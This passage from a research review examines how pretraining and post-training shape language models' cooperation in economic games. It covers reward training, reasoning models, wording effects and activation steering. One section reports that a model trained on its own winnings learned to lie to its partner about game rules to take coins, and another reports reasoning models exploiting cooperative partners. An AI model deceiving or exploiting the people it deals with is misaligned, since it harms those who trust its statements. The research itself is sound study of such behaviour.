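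Liu and colleagues call this fall the memory curse and suggest that it reinforces itself. Suppose a player defects in round 10 by chance. A partner that sees only the last two rounds can no longer see the defection by round 13, but one that sees the last forty can see it through round 50. If the partner defects in response, it adds another defection to the record, and two players who retaliate easily but rarely forgive may stop cooperating altogether.

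One test gives this explanation some support. Liu and colleagues showed the post-trained models fixed, saved records of earlier public goods games and asked for a single decision. When the prompt said that play would probably continue, showing the record instead of hiding it lowered contributions by 16.3 points in models trained on example answers and by 22.0 points in models trained on preferences or rewards. They did not run this test on base models.

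Most of the deeper fall in cooperation came from the first stage of post-training, in which models train on example answers. This stage added 6.9 points to the base models' decline. Training on preferences or rewards added another 2.8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. InternLM2 was an exception, since cooperation fell by 7.6 points in its base model but only 2.8 in its final version.

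When the models could see forty rounds, the post-trained ones were also less cooperative overall. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of three players can accept a loss to benefit the other two. Base models did so 54 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for models trained on example answers and 10 percent for those trained on preferences or rewards. This seems to support Downes and colleagues' suggestion that models' excess cooperation comes from pretraining.

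The results for individual families complicate this. The table shows how often each version contributed in the public goods game with forty rounds visible, averaged over payoff settings.

| Family | Base model | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
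| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |

In four of the seven families, the final version contributed more than the base model. The average fell because three base models contributed almost every time, though probably not out of generosity. The SmolLM2 base model contributed just as often when each unit returned 0.4 to every player as when it returned 0.8. In the traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a sum and do well together only if both sums are high, the same model chose sums close to the lowest allowed. It may have been continuing the pattern in its record of past rounds, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do.

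If the three nearly constant base models are a quirk, the public goods results are weak evidence that post-training makes models stingier. The three-player prisoner's dilemma provides stronger evidence, because the final version cooperated less than the base model in six of the seven families.

The base models' scores also raise a problem for the argument from shared pretraining. They ranged from 10 to 100 percent, although all the models had learned mainly from large collections of human text. Either the differences between their corpora matter a good deal, or a base model's score in this game is a poor measure of generosity. Either way, it is risky to assume that two companies' models were alike before post-training.

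Post-trained models responded more to changes in the payoffs. When the return on each contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions dropped by about 10 points in both post-trained versions and by about 3 points in the base models. Post-trained models may therefore cooperate less partly because they respond more strongly to the payoffs and to the instruction to earn points. If so, they followed that instruction badly, because groups that contributed less in the public goods game also earned less.

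Further training can raise cooperation again. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through seven stages in five of the games. With forty rounds visible, cooperation was 46.0 percent in the base model and 38.6 percent after training on human preferences. It rose to 53.1 percent after a stage that rewarded the model for following explicit requirements in instructions, and stayed between 52 and 54 percent through the stages that rewarded mathematics, coding and software repair. None of the stages after preference training was designed to increase cooperation.

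A test of single decisions could miss some of these changes. Models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those trained only on example answers in a one-off public goods game, but 0.8 percentage points less often over 200 rounds with forty rounds visible.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, mostly to make them better at mathematics and programming. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared such models with ordinary models from the same developers. They used six games, three about cooperation and three about punishment, and ran 100 trials of each for every model. In the cooperation games, the reasoning versions gave less across the board:

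| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, then 42% | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, then 30% | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49%, then 28% | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41%, then 32% | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

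Claude's cooperation barely fell, so reasoning doesn't inevitably make a model defect. OpenAI's o1 defected in 84 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas, but selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because o1 was usually fair in dictator games, where its partner had no say. It gave 42 percent of the money on average in those games, with nothing in 16 percent of them and an average of half in the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1 may have predicted that its partner would defect, or calculated that defection earns more whatever the partner does.

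The punishment games measured whether a model would give up money to penalise someone who had behaved unfairly. When the victim was a third party, GPT-4o paid to punish in 98 percent of trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59 percent. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning versions punished less than their non-reasoning versions in one game and more in the other two.

Li and Shirado also formed groups of four that played ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it took a share of what they contributed. Those partners contributed less as the rounds went on.

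*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and each copy received 20 new tokens per round. The program multiplied the common pool by 1.6 before sharing it out. In every round, players chose to join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or a group without that option. The prompts gave the rules but no goal.

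Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, or 94 percent. The other three ordinary models contributed between 69 and 74 percent. Among the reasoning models, contributions ranged from 27 percent for o1-mini to 63 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low setting to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, which is evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less giving.

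Work from 2026 doesn't show a consistent effect of reasoning on cooperation. Affonso's 25 models included three pairs that allow a comparison with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5 to 26.5 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano fit the 2025 findings better. Both reason before they answer, though Affonso doesn't class them as reasoning models, and they had the lowest cooperation rates of all 25.

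The difference in game length may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Shirado's comparison used single decisions, in which careful calculation favours defection. Most of Affonso's games ran for ten rounds, so a model that planned ahead could benefit from keeping its partner cooperative. Both studies tested R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Training on mathematics doesn't affect every model the same way either. It left Nemotron-Cascade about as cooperative as before, but DeepSeekMath's contributions in the public goods game fell from 36 to 4 percent after the stage that rewarded it for solving maths problems. So the effect of reasoning on generosity probably depends on the model and the game.

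### Rewarding a model for its own winnings

Rewarding a model for mathematics could affect how it plays games only as a side effect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, instead rewarded models for the points they won in games. They started with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models already trained as assistants and had each model play against itself in three dilemmas. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they called the options A and B and did not name the game.

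The training method plays several games from the same starting point and gives each player's moves a score, called the advantage. In simplified form it is

A = G − (average G in the other games),

where G is the player's own total from that point on. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose partner cooperates half the time earns 3 per round on average by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Unless the partner retaliates reliably, games with more defection therefore score above average, and training makes defection more common. The partner is learning the same lesson. Before long both defect and earn 1, and cooperating alone would earn 0, so neither can gain by changing back on its own.

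All the model families that Piche and colleagues tested ended up playing greedily in all three dilemmas, though nobody had given them selfish text or told them to be selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had all started with higher scores than mutual defection gives.

In the third dilemma, Trust-and-Split, two players split ten coins, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, the two average 50 points each per round. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. Models rewarded in training for their own winnings told each other honestly which hand they held, but then both greedily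 asked for all ten coins.

A model trained against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, also learned to lie. For example, it sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its winnings fell as training went on.

Rewarding both players for their combined winnings produced the opposite behaviour. These models averaged 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, but they also became easy to exploit. Against a greedy model, they earned 17.5 points while it earned 50.6.

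Piche and colleagues therefore tried a third kind of training, Advantage Alignment, which makes a player's treatment of its partner depend on how the game has gone so far. It replaces the first player's advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + β · P(t) · A₂(t),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the effect, and P(t) adds up the first player's earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting for more. If the game has been going well for the first player, P(t) is positive, and training favours moves that also help its partner. If it has been going badly, P(t) is negative and training favours moves that hurt the partner.

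This training mostly produced reciprocal play. In one set of prisoner's dilemma runs, models trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with each other, close to the 3 points for full cooperation, while models trained without the extra term averaged 1. In Trust-and-Split, models trained with the term averaged 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against a greedy opponent, which scored 30.0. The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on a model from the Olmo 3 family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

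This is stronger evidence than Affonso's comparison, because Piche and colleagues changed the later training themselves. They started from the same model each time. Rewarding it for its own winnings made it greedy, and rewarding it for the pair's combined winnings made it trusting. To make it mostly reciprocal, they still rewarded it for its own winnings, but they changed how training scored its moves and had it practise against earlier versions of itself as well as the current one. But the models were tested on the games they had trained on, so the results don't show whether they would behave the same way in other tasks.

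### What later training leaves in place

Later training can clearly change how a model plays, but the pretraining text may also influence it. Assistants built from one base model share the same pretraining, so comparing them can show what post-training changes, but not how they would have behaved if the base model had learned from different text.

There is also evidence that a model can keep a way of playing that it rarely shows. Li and Shirado changed GPT-4o's play without retraining it. It contributed in 96 percent of one-off public goods games when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when they had it work through the decision in fifteen steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one list ended with a reminder to look after its own interests, so the steps may have given it a selfish goal as well as more time to think. Either way, post-training had not removed its ability to play selfishly.

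Fully trained assistants can also plan selfishly when asked. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three dilemmas, some for a selfish player and some for one who puts the group first, and then turn them into computer programs. In simulations where users copied whoever was earning more, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups and total winnings were low. A model's default generosity may therefore matter less in practice than what its users ask for.

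The mathematics of some post-training methods suggests how earlier habits could survive. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to the version they started from. If training balances the reward against this penalty perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p_old is the probability before this stage, r is the reward, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Four of the seven families that Liu and colleagues studied used a preference method derived from this formula.

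Suppose a model shares $10 equally 60 percent of the time and keeps it all 40 percent of the time, so the odds of sharing are 1.5 to 1. If the reward for sharing is higher by twice β, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model shares 92 percent of the time. If both answers earn the same reward, the odds don't change. In this idealised account, post-training changes the earlier habit only where it rewards one choice more than the other. In practice, training on one kind of question also affects answers to others, and the habit that survives may come from the example answers rather than from pretraining.

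Researchers could separate the two influences by training base models on matched corpora, such as posts by people who resell used cars and posts by people who help strangers repair their cars, and then giving copies of each model the same two kinds of post-training. If later training decides everything, models with the same post-training should play games the same way whichever corpus they started from. The closest evidence so far is the fading of the dark traits in *Alignment Pretraining*, but those scores come from a personality test, not games.

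## The view that game play reflects familiar wording, not a disposition

Sceptics doubt that a model's score in a game indicates how it would treat people elsewhere, though researchers who stress pretraining and those who stress post-training mostly agree that it does. Sceptics point out that the games are famous, so a pretraining corpus contains their rules, the theory of how a selfish player should act, and reports of how people really played. A model that splits $10 evenly may be repeating the most common answer in that writing. Even a model that doesn't recognise the game may react to its vocabulary. People usually write about cooperation with approval, so a model could favour the word "cooperate" without working out how either option affects anyone.

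If a model cooperates less in a game after training on selfish forum posts, the posts may have made it less considerate, or they may only have weakened its preference for the word that labels the cooperative choice. In the second case, it would be as honest as before outside the game, for example when telling a tenant about a faulty boiler.

Few studies can show whether a model's game play reflects familiar wording or a disposition. A 2025 review by Anthis and colleagues, cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), found that only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios.

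### The word "cooperate"

Rewording a game can change how much a model cooperates even when the payoffs stay the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compared three descriptions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Models cooperated more when the instructions used moral language than when they used standard game theory terms or stressed risk. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two such prompts. Both instruct the model to maximise its own points, but the standard prompt calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moral one lets the player cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain".

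A considerate person might react to that change too, since "exploit" makes it clear who gets hurt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, made a cleaner change by giving the options meaningless names. They tested four post-trained open models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and instructions to maximise its own total. The prompt identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma and gave its Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to defect.

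When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama 3 8B cooperated in about 2 percent of rounds. When the prompt told the models to think step by step before answering, the larger ones mostly defected, as several of Li and Shirado's reasoning models did. Llama 3 70B almost never cooperated, and the 32B and 72B Qwen models cooperated on average in at most 22 and 15 percent of rounds, respectively. The models cooperated more when the prompt let them reason privately before deciding, but the results varied widely between runs. With that prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated in roughly half to two-thirds of rounds.

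Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then went back to one-word answers and changed the description of the game step by step. They removed the statement of the equilibrium, then the game's name. Next they rescaled the payoffs from 0, 1, 3 and 5 to 1, 3, 7 and 11, which still leaves defection the better choice for a selfish player. Finally, they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

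| Description | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Not named, Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating almost every time until the word "Cooperate" was removed. Llama 3 8B had looked selfish, but without the name of the game it cooperated about half the time, although the incentives were the same. It had probably defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma and gave the textbook answer.

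When the moves were labeled Circle and Square, the three larger models cooperated at rates close to the 50 percent that random choice would give, so they may have lost track of the game rather than become less cooperative. To test this more widely, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. Six were dilemmas in which both players do worse if each follows their own interests. In those six, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B never exceeded 1 percent.

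The low rates don't mean that all the models had calculated which choices would benefit them. Qwen 2.5 72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B's in none. Qwen 2.5 72B looked fairly selfish in the random dilemmas but cooperated 47 percent of the time in the disguised prisoner's dilemma, so even its play was inconsistent.

Other experiments show that models can cooperate without the word. Qwen 2.5 7B always did so in Gao and Raffo's games, where the options were colours, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually did in Affonso's, where they were letters. The Opus result is better evidence of cooperation because Opus responded to what its partner did, whereas Qwen could have got its perfect score by always picking the same colour, for whatever reason.

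*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with neutral labels. Its experiments included a prisoner's dilemma with options called green and blue, and a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Both selfish and generous players should always cooperate in the harmony game. Models that didn't reason before answering cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, which means that many of their choices served neither motive.

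### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the source of the cooperation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that final conversion early, after each layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. They kept only the scores for the two action words, c for "Cooperate" and d for "Defect", and turned them into a probability:

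P(Cooperate) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵈ).

They averaged the readings over 50 prompts in which both players had defected in every earlier round. In Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was the more likely word for the first 24 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose steeply to 0.95 near the end and fell to 0.39 at the last layer. It also rose late in the larger models, reaching 0.97 in both Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but ended higher, at 0.82 and 0.59 respectively.

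The late surge in Llama 3 8B disappeared when the options were labeled Circle and Square. It was also absent in six of the random games, where the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words trigger a "cooperative override" that suppresses the selfish choice.

The surge is real, but "override" may be too strong a term for it. A reading from layer 20 shows what the model would output if processing stopped there. Processing always continues, so the early lean towards "Defect" need not be a decision that later layers reverse. The final readings also don't match how the models played after reasoning step by step. Llama 3 70B had the highest probability of cooperating, 0.82, but almost always defected when it reasoned first. The lens readings were taken before any reasoning, and from prompts without the chat formatting used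 in the games.

In the base version of Llama 3 8B, by comparison, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked at about 0.99, and did not fall back at the end. Instruction training therefore seems to have restrained a preference that pretraining had already produced. This fits Downes and colleagues' suggestion that models' excess cooperation comes from pretraining. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed this preference from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they call this an interpretation, not a measured result.

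The comparison covers one pair of models and one game, and it uses an older set of prompts that the researchers have since replaced in their main analysis. The finding is also about how the models respond to a word. The case that pretraining taught the base model to cooperate would be stronger if the model preferred Circle whenever Circle was the cooperative option.

### Measuring how far behaviour carries over

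In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) developed a general way to measure how well a model's behaviour under some descriptions of a task predicts its behaviour under another. Their seven tasks were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a choice between two lotteries, a two-player game with random payoffs, and a "beauty contest", in which whoever guesses closest to a given multiple of the group's average guess wins.

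ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the 40 alternative descriptions of each task. In one version of the dictator game, the money was a surprise performance bonus, and in another it was left over from a research project. The rules stayed the same, while the sums of money and other numbers varied between decisions.

The method fits two simple rules to a model's choices. One comes from its choices under a set of descriptions, and the other from its choices under a new description. Each rule is a linear regression that predicts the choice from the numbers in the task, such as the amount to divide. Both rules then predict the same held-out choices under the new description. Dong and colleagues sort the predictions into up to 20 bins and compare the two rules with a statistic called total variation distance:

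TV = ½ Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|,

where P(a, b) is the share of cases in which the model chose a and the carried-over rule's prediction fell in bin b, and Q(a, b) is the same share for the new description's own rule. The result is 0 if the two sets of pairs are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

For example, half the decisions in a dictator game might involve $400 and half $800. If the model gives away half the money under the earlier descriptions, the carried-over rule predicts gifts of $200 and $400. If the model gives $200 every time under the new description, the rule fitted there predicts $200 every time. With the new rule, every pair is "gave $200, predicted $200". With the carried-over rule, half the pairs are the same and half are "gave $200, predicted $400". The distance between the two distributions of pairs is ½(|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5.

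Across GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models, the average distance was 0.349. It varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | 0.20 |
| Two-player game with random payoffs | 0.20 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

The distances were largest in the four games about sharing money, which researchers use to measure selfishness. Asking models to reason first lowered the average distance across all games from 0.373 to 0.326 but raised it in the ultimatum game. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the best results in the three tasks it attempted, but none of them was about sharing money, so its results don't show whether stronger reasoning makes generosity more consistent.

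These numbers make the problem look larger than it probably is. The statistic depends on whether two predictions fall in the same bin, not on how far apart they are. If the carried-over rule in the example had predicted $210 instead of $400, and the boundary between bins lay at $205, the statistic would still be 0.5. Dong and colleagues also found that using the carried-over rule raised ordinary prediction error by only about 3 percent when models answered directly and 1 percent when they reasoned first.

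Two descriptions of a game can have the same payoffs but differ morally. Someone with a stable sense of fairness might keep a bonus they had earned but share money left over from a group's research budget. A human comparison group would show how much of the variation across descriptions is peculiar to models.

Some models hardly react to rewording. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a dictator game in ten neutral wordings and also varied the amount, the unit and the general instructions. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied its split widely and was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". The steady models might have a stable preference for fairness, or they might choose an even split because it is the most familiar answer.

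### Whether models copy published experiments

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, considered the simplest form of familiarity, which they called "Parrot Mode", in which a model repeats economists' published results. Six models proposed how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The prompts explained the rules without naming the game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI.

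The models also explained their offers, and Araujo and Uhlig judge from these explanations that copying plays little to no role. They warn in the same paper that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at an offer, so the explanations are weak evidence for that judgment.

The offers are better evidence. A model that copied the published human results would offer about what people do, which is a little over 40 percent on average and most often half. GPT-5 Mini offered 7.5 percent on average, Gemma 3 27B 23.2 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B 67.9 percent. Llama 3.3 70B's average of 44.1 percent is close to the human one, but it offered roughly 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself against another AI and about 20 percent when advising a person.

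A model could still be copying game theory when it plays. Some models followed the standard textbook solution, offering almost nothing on the grounds that a rational player accepts any positive amount. Others misused game theory terms. They called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing, or justified their offers in a single-round game by tit for tat, a strategy that needs repeated rounds. These mistakes suggest that familiar language affects how models explain their offers, and perhaps the offers too.

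### Looking for something more stable

One reply to the sceptics is that models play too differently to be reproducing the same texts. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in very different styles, although they have presumably all learned from the same literature. This is a good argument against simple recall, but a weaker one against the idea that models react to wording, because two models could react to the same word in different ways.

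Another reply is that researchers can examine more than a model's stated choices. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to find what a model predicts about people before it has any evidence about them. They showed it five past trust games and asked what share of the money the next receiver would return. A program used the answer to generate five new games, showed them to the model and asked again, for 30 rounds.

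If the model combines its expectations with the evidence in the standard Bayesian way, its new estimate is

(s · μ + 75 · r) / (s + 75),

where r is the share returned in the five games, μ is the share that the model expected beforehand, and s is the weight of that expectation. The 75 is the total number of dollars the receivers got in the five games. Suppose μ is 0.4, s is 25 and the first games show a return of 0.8. If each new set of games matches the last estimate exactly, the estimates go from 0.8 to 0.7, then 0.625, and gradually approach 0.4. The starting evidence fades and the model's own expectation remains.

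Yan and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to the human record, in which receivers return 37 percent on average, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 expected lower returns. The researchers then tried to predict how much GPT-4.1 would return when it played as the receiver. Predictions based on its own elicited expectations had a typical error of 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.127 for predictions based on the human record.

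The familiarity objection applies to this method too. Yan and colleagues prompt the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher and describe a standard trust game to it. A model that had learned the published results would give a number close to 37 percent, so a sceptic would expect GPT-4.1's close match. The researchers also ask the model to predict what other people will do, not to make its own choice. They acknowledge that their method assumes stable expectations, but GPT-4.1's average estimate ranged from 0.30 to 0.45 depending on who had sent the money.

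Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested whether another indirect measure predicts what models choose. Twenty-four models sorted words such as "caring" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest, then chose between selfish and generous options in 17 scenarios. All of them linked kind words with helping others, but the strength of the link was only weakly correlated with their choices (0.22). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.57. When asked directly, the models overstated their altruism, rating it at 77.5 percent on average but choosing the generous option 65.6 percent of the time.

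The best evidence for a stable tendency comes from changing a model's internal activity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model pairs of dictator-game prompts that differed only in whether they called it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1 percent of the money when called generous and 22.1 percent when called selfish.

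They picked out 2,048 features that differed between the two versions and did so consistently when they changed the amounts and wording. From 655 of these they built a direction f, which points from the selfish pattern of activity towards the generous one. They then removed the persona from the prompt and changed the model's activity h at each layer to

h + α · f,

where a positive α pushes the model towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern.

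The direction came only from the dictator game, but it also changed play in other games. As the sender in a trust game, the model normally passed on 16.4 percent of its money. It passed on 43.2 percent with α at 1 and 2.8 percent with α at −1. Contributions in the public goods game moved the same way. The answers to three short number puzzles hardly changed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

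A pattern inside the model affects how it shares money across several tasks, which is hard to explain if every game triggers its own memorised answer. However, Zhang and colleagues found the pattern by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so it may be what the model uses to play a role, which Phelps and Russell had already shown that models can do. The pattern may also represent equal division more than kindness. Pushing the model towards generosity raised its offers in the ultimatum game, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept, and a purely generous player would have no reason to demand more. The study used only well-known games and tested one fairly small model.

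Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama 3 8B that is harder to read as a general disposition to cooperate. Setting its strength at one layer raised the probability of "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 0.925. They also tested it in the stag hunt, where two hunters get 4 points each if both go for the stag, while a hunter who goes for a hare is sure of 3. The same change that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to choose the hare, which leaves a partner who went for the stag with nothing. When they repeated the search with new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction, and setting its strength in the same way had little effect.

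### Checks for a claim of transfer

Wording affects a model's score, but an experiment on training text compares two copies of the model. Suppose a copy trained on neutral text gives away 45 percent of its money under one description of the game and 25 percent under another, while a copy trained on selfish text gives 30 and 10 percent. Changing the description lowers giving by 20 points in each copy, but the selfish text lowers it by 15 points under both descriptions. If that 15-point gap vanished whenever the options had neutral names, the training would have changed how the model responds to words. Researchers should test both copies under many descriptions and report the gap for each.

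Researchers should also randomise the labels and the order of the options, and in some trials attach "Defect" to the generous choice. In those trials, a model disposed to be generous will choose "Defect" if it responds to the consequences rather than the word.

Testing whether a result depends on wording requires rewriting the prompt, not just repeating it. A study that runs each of ten descriptions of a game 100 times has 1,000 decisions but only ten observations of how the effect varies with wording, so its margin of error should be based on the ten descriptions.

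A copy may also cooperate less because it misunderstands the game. Before the test, researchers can ask each copy what both players would earn from each pair of choices, and include a harmony game, in which a player never earns less by cooperating. If a copy trained on selfish text does worse than the neutral copy on these checks, the training may have damaged its understanding, so its lower cooperation rate in a dilemma is not good evidence of selfishness.

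Researchers should include some unfamiliar tasks, and relabelling a familiar one may not be enough. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game of claiming numbers that add up to 15. Models often recognised it from the rules alone. They recognised it much less often when the researchers added 5 to every number or turned the game into a story, yet their play held up fairly well. Models can evidently reason about a game they haven't identified, so researchers can test generosity with random payoffs and invented situations, such as two departments sharing a repair budget. Searching the models' written reasoning for the names of famous games would help show whether the disguise had worked.

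As a further check, researchers could measure the model's internal features without steering it toward or away from giving. They could find a feature linked to giving in the original model and see whether it is weaker in the copy trained on selfish text. They could then test whether its strength predicts how much each copy gives in tasks that weren't used to find it.

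## Does changing what the text says about people change how a model treats them?

Kumar and colleagues published their experiment on descriptive text in October 2026. They trained copies of one model on articles that differed in the motive they attributed to users of AI assistants, then had the copies play economic games.

The three views imply different results. If models take on the tendencies of their authors, the articles should make little difference, because a single author wrote them all. If post-training determines how an assistant behaves, the articles might change what a model assumes about its users but leave its generosity mostly unchanged. The experiment is a weak test of this second view, because Kumar and colleagues trained the models on the articles after post-training. If how a model plays games depends on familiar wording, the effects should be largest in games that use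 the articles' vocabulary, such as "AI-assistant users", and weaken in others.

Simple caution could also lower the amounts a model sends in the trust game, but it would not explain lower giving in the dictator game.

### Four versions of each article

Kumar and colleagues took their scenarios from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use AI. The scenarios cover 189 kinds of user, from lawyers to home cooks. The open model Gemma 4 31B wrote each outline with a gap for the user's purpose. It then filled the gap in four ways and wrote a full article for each, keeping the names, genre and approximate length the same.

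In one set, a product manager uses an AI assistant to draft a strategy document. In the prosocial version, the manager wants the product to work for people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancing version, the manager hopes to gain standing at work, and in the task-only version, the manager just needs to finish the document. In the antisocial version, the manager exaggerates the project's prospects to trick executives into approving a bigger budget, leaving the engineers with impossible deadlines.

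Each article also presents its motive as the main reason people in general use AI assistants. When another model sorted 500 of the articles by motive without being told which version each one was, its labels matched Gemma's every time. The articles are therefore much blunter than most real writing, which rarely attributes one motive to everyone.

Each corpus held about 11 million words, and training went through it roughly three times. The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the repeat used Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The results below are for Qwen unless Olmo is named.

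The articles greatly changed the models' stated beliefs. The original model agreed that users mostly exploit others in 6.7 percent of its answers, while the models trained on the antisocial articles agreed in 97.8 percent. On a 1-to-5 questionnaire measure of trust in people generally, they averaged 1.7, compared with 4.0 for the original model. Kumar and colleagues also used simple facts about cities and translations to find a direction in the original model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Along this direction, each trained model represented the claims in its own corpus as truer than those in the other three, which suggests that the models had done more than memorise a phrase to repeat when asked.

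### Trust and giving

Prosocial models expected more money back in the trust game than antisocial models did, and they sent more to strangers and to AI-assistant users. But both kinds of model sent more than the original, even though text about exploitative people had made the antisocial models express less trust. With no record of the other player's past behaviour, the original model sent a stranger $1.54 of its $10 and the antisocial models sent $3.47. The original sent an AI-assistant user $0.42 and the antisocial models sent $3.01.

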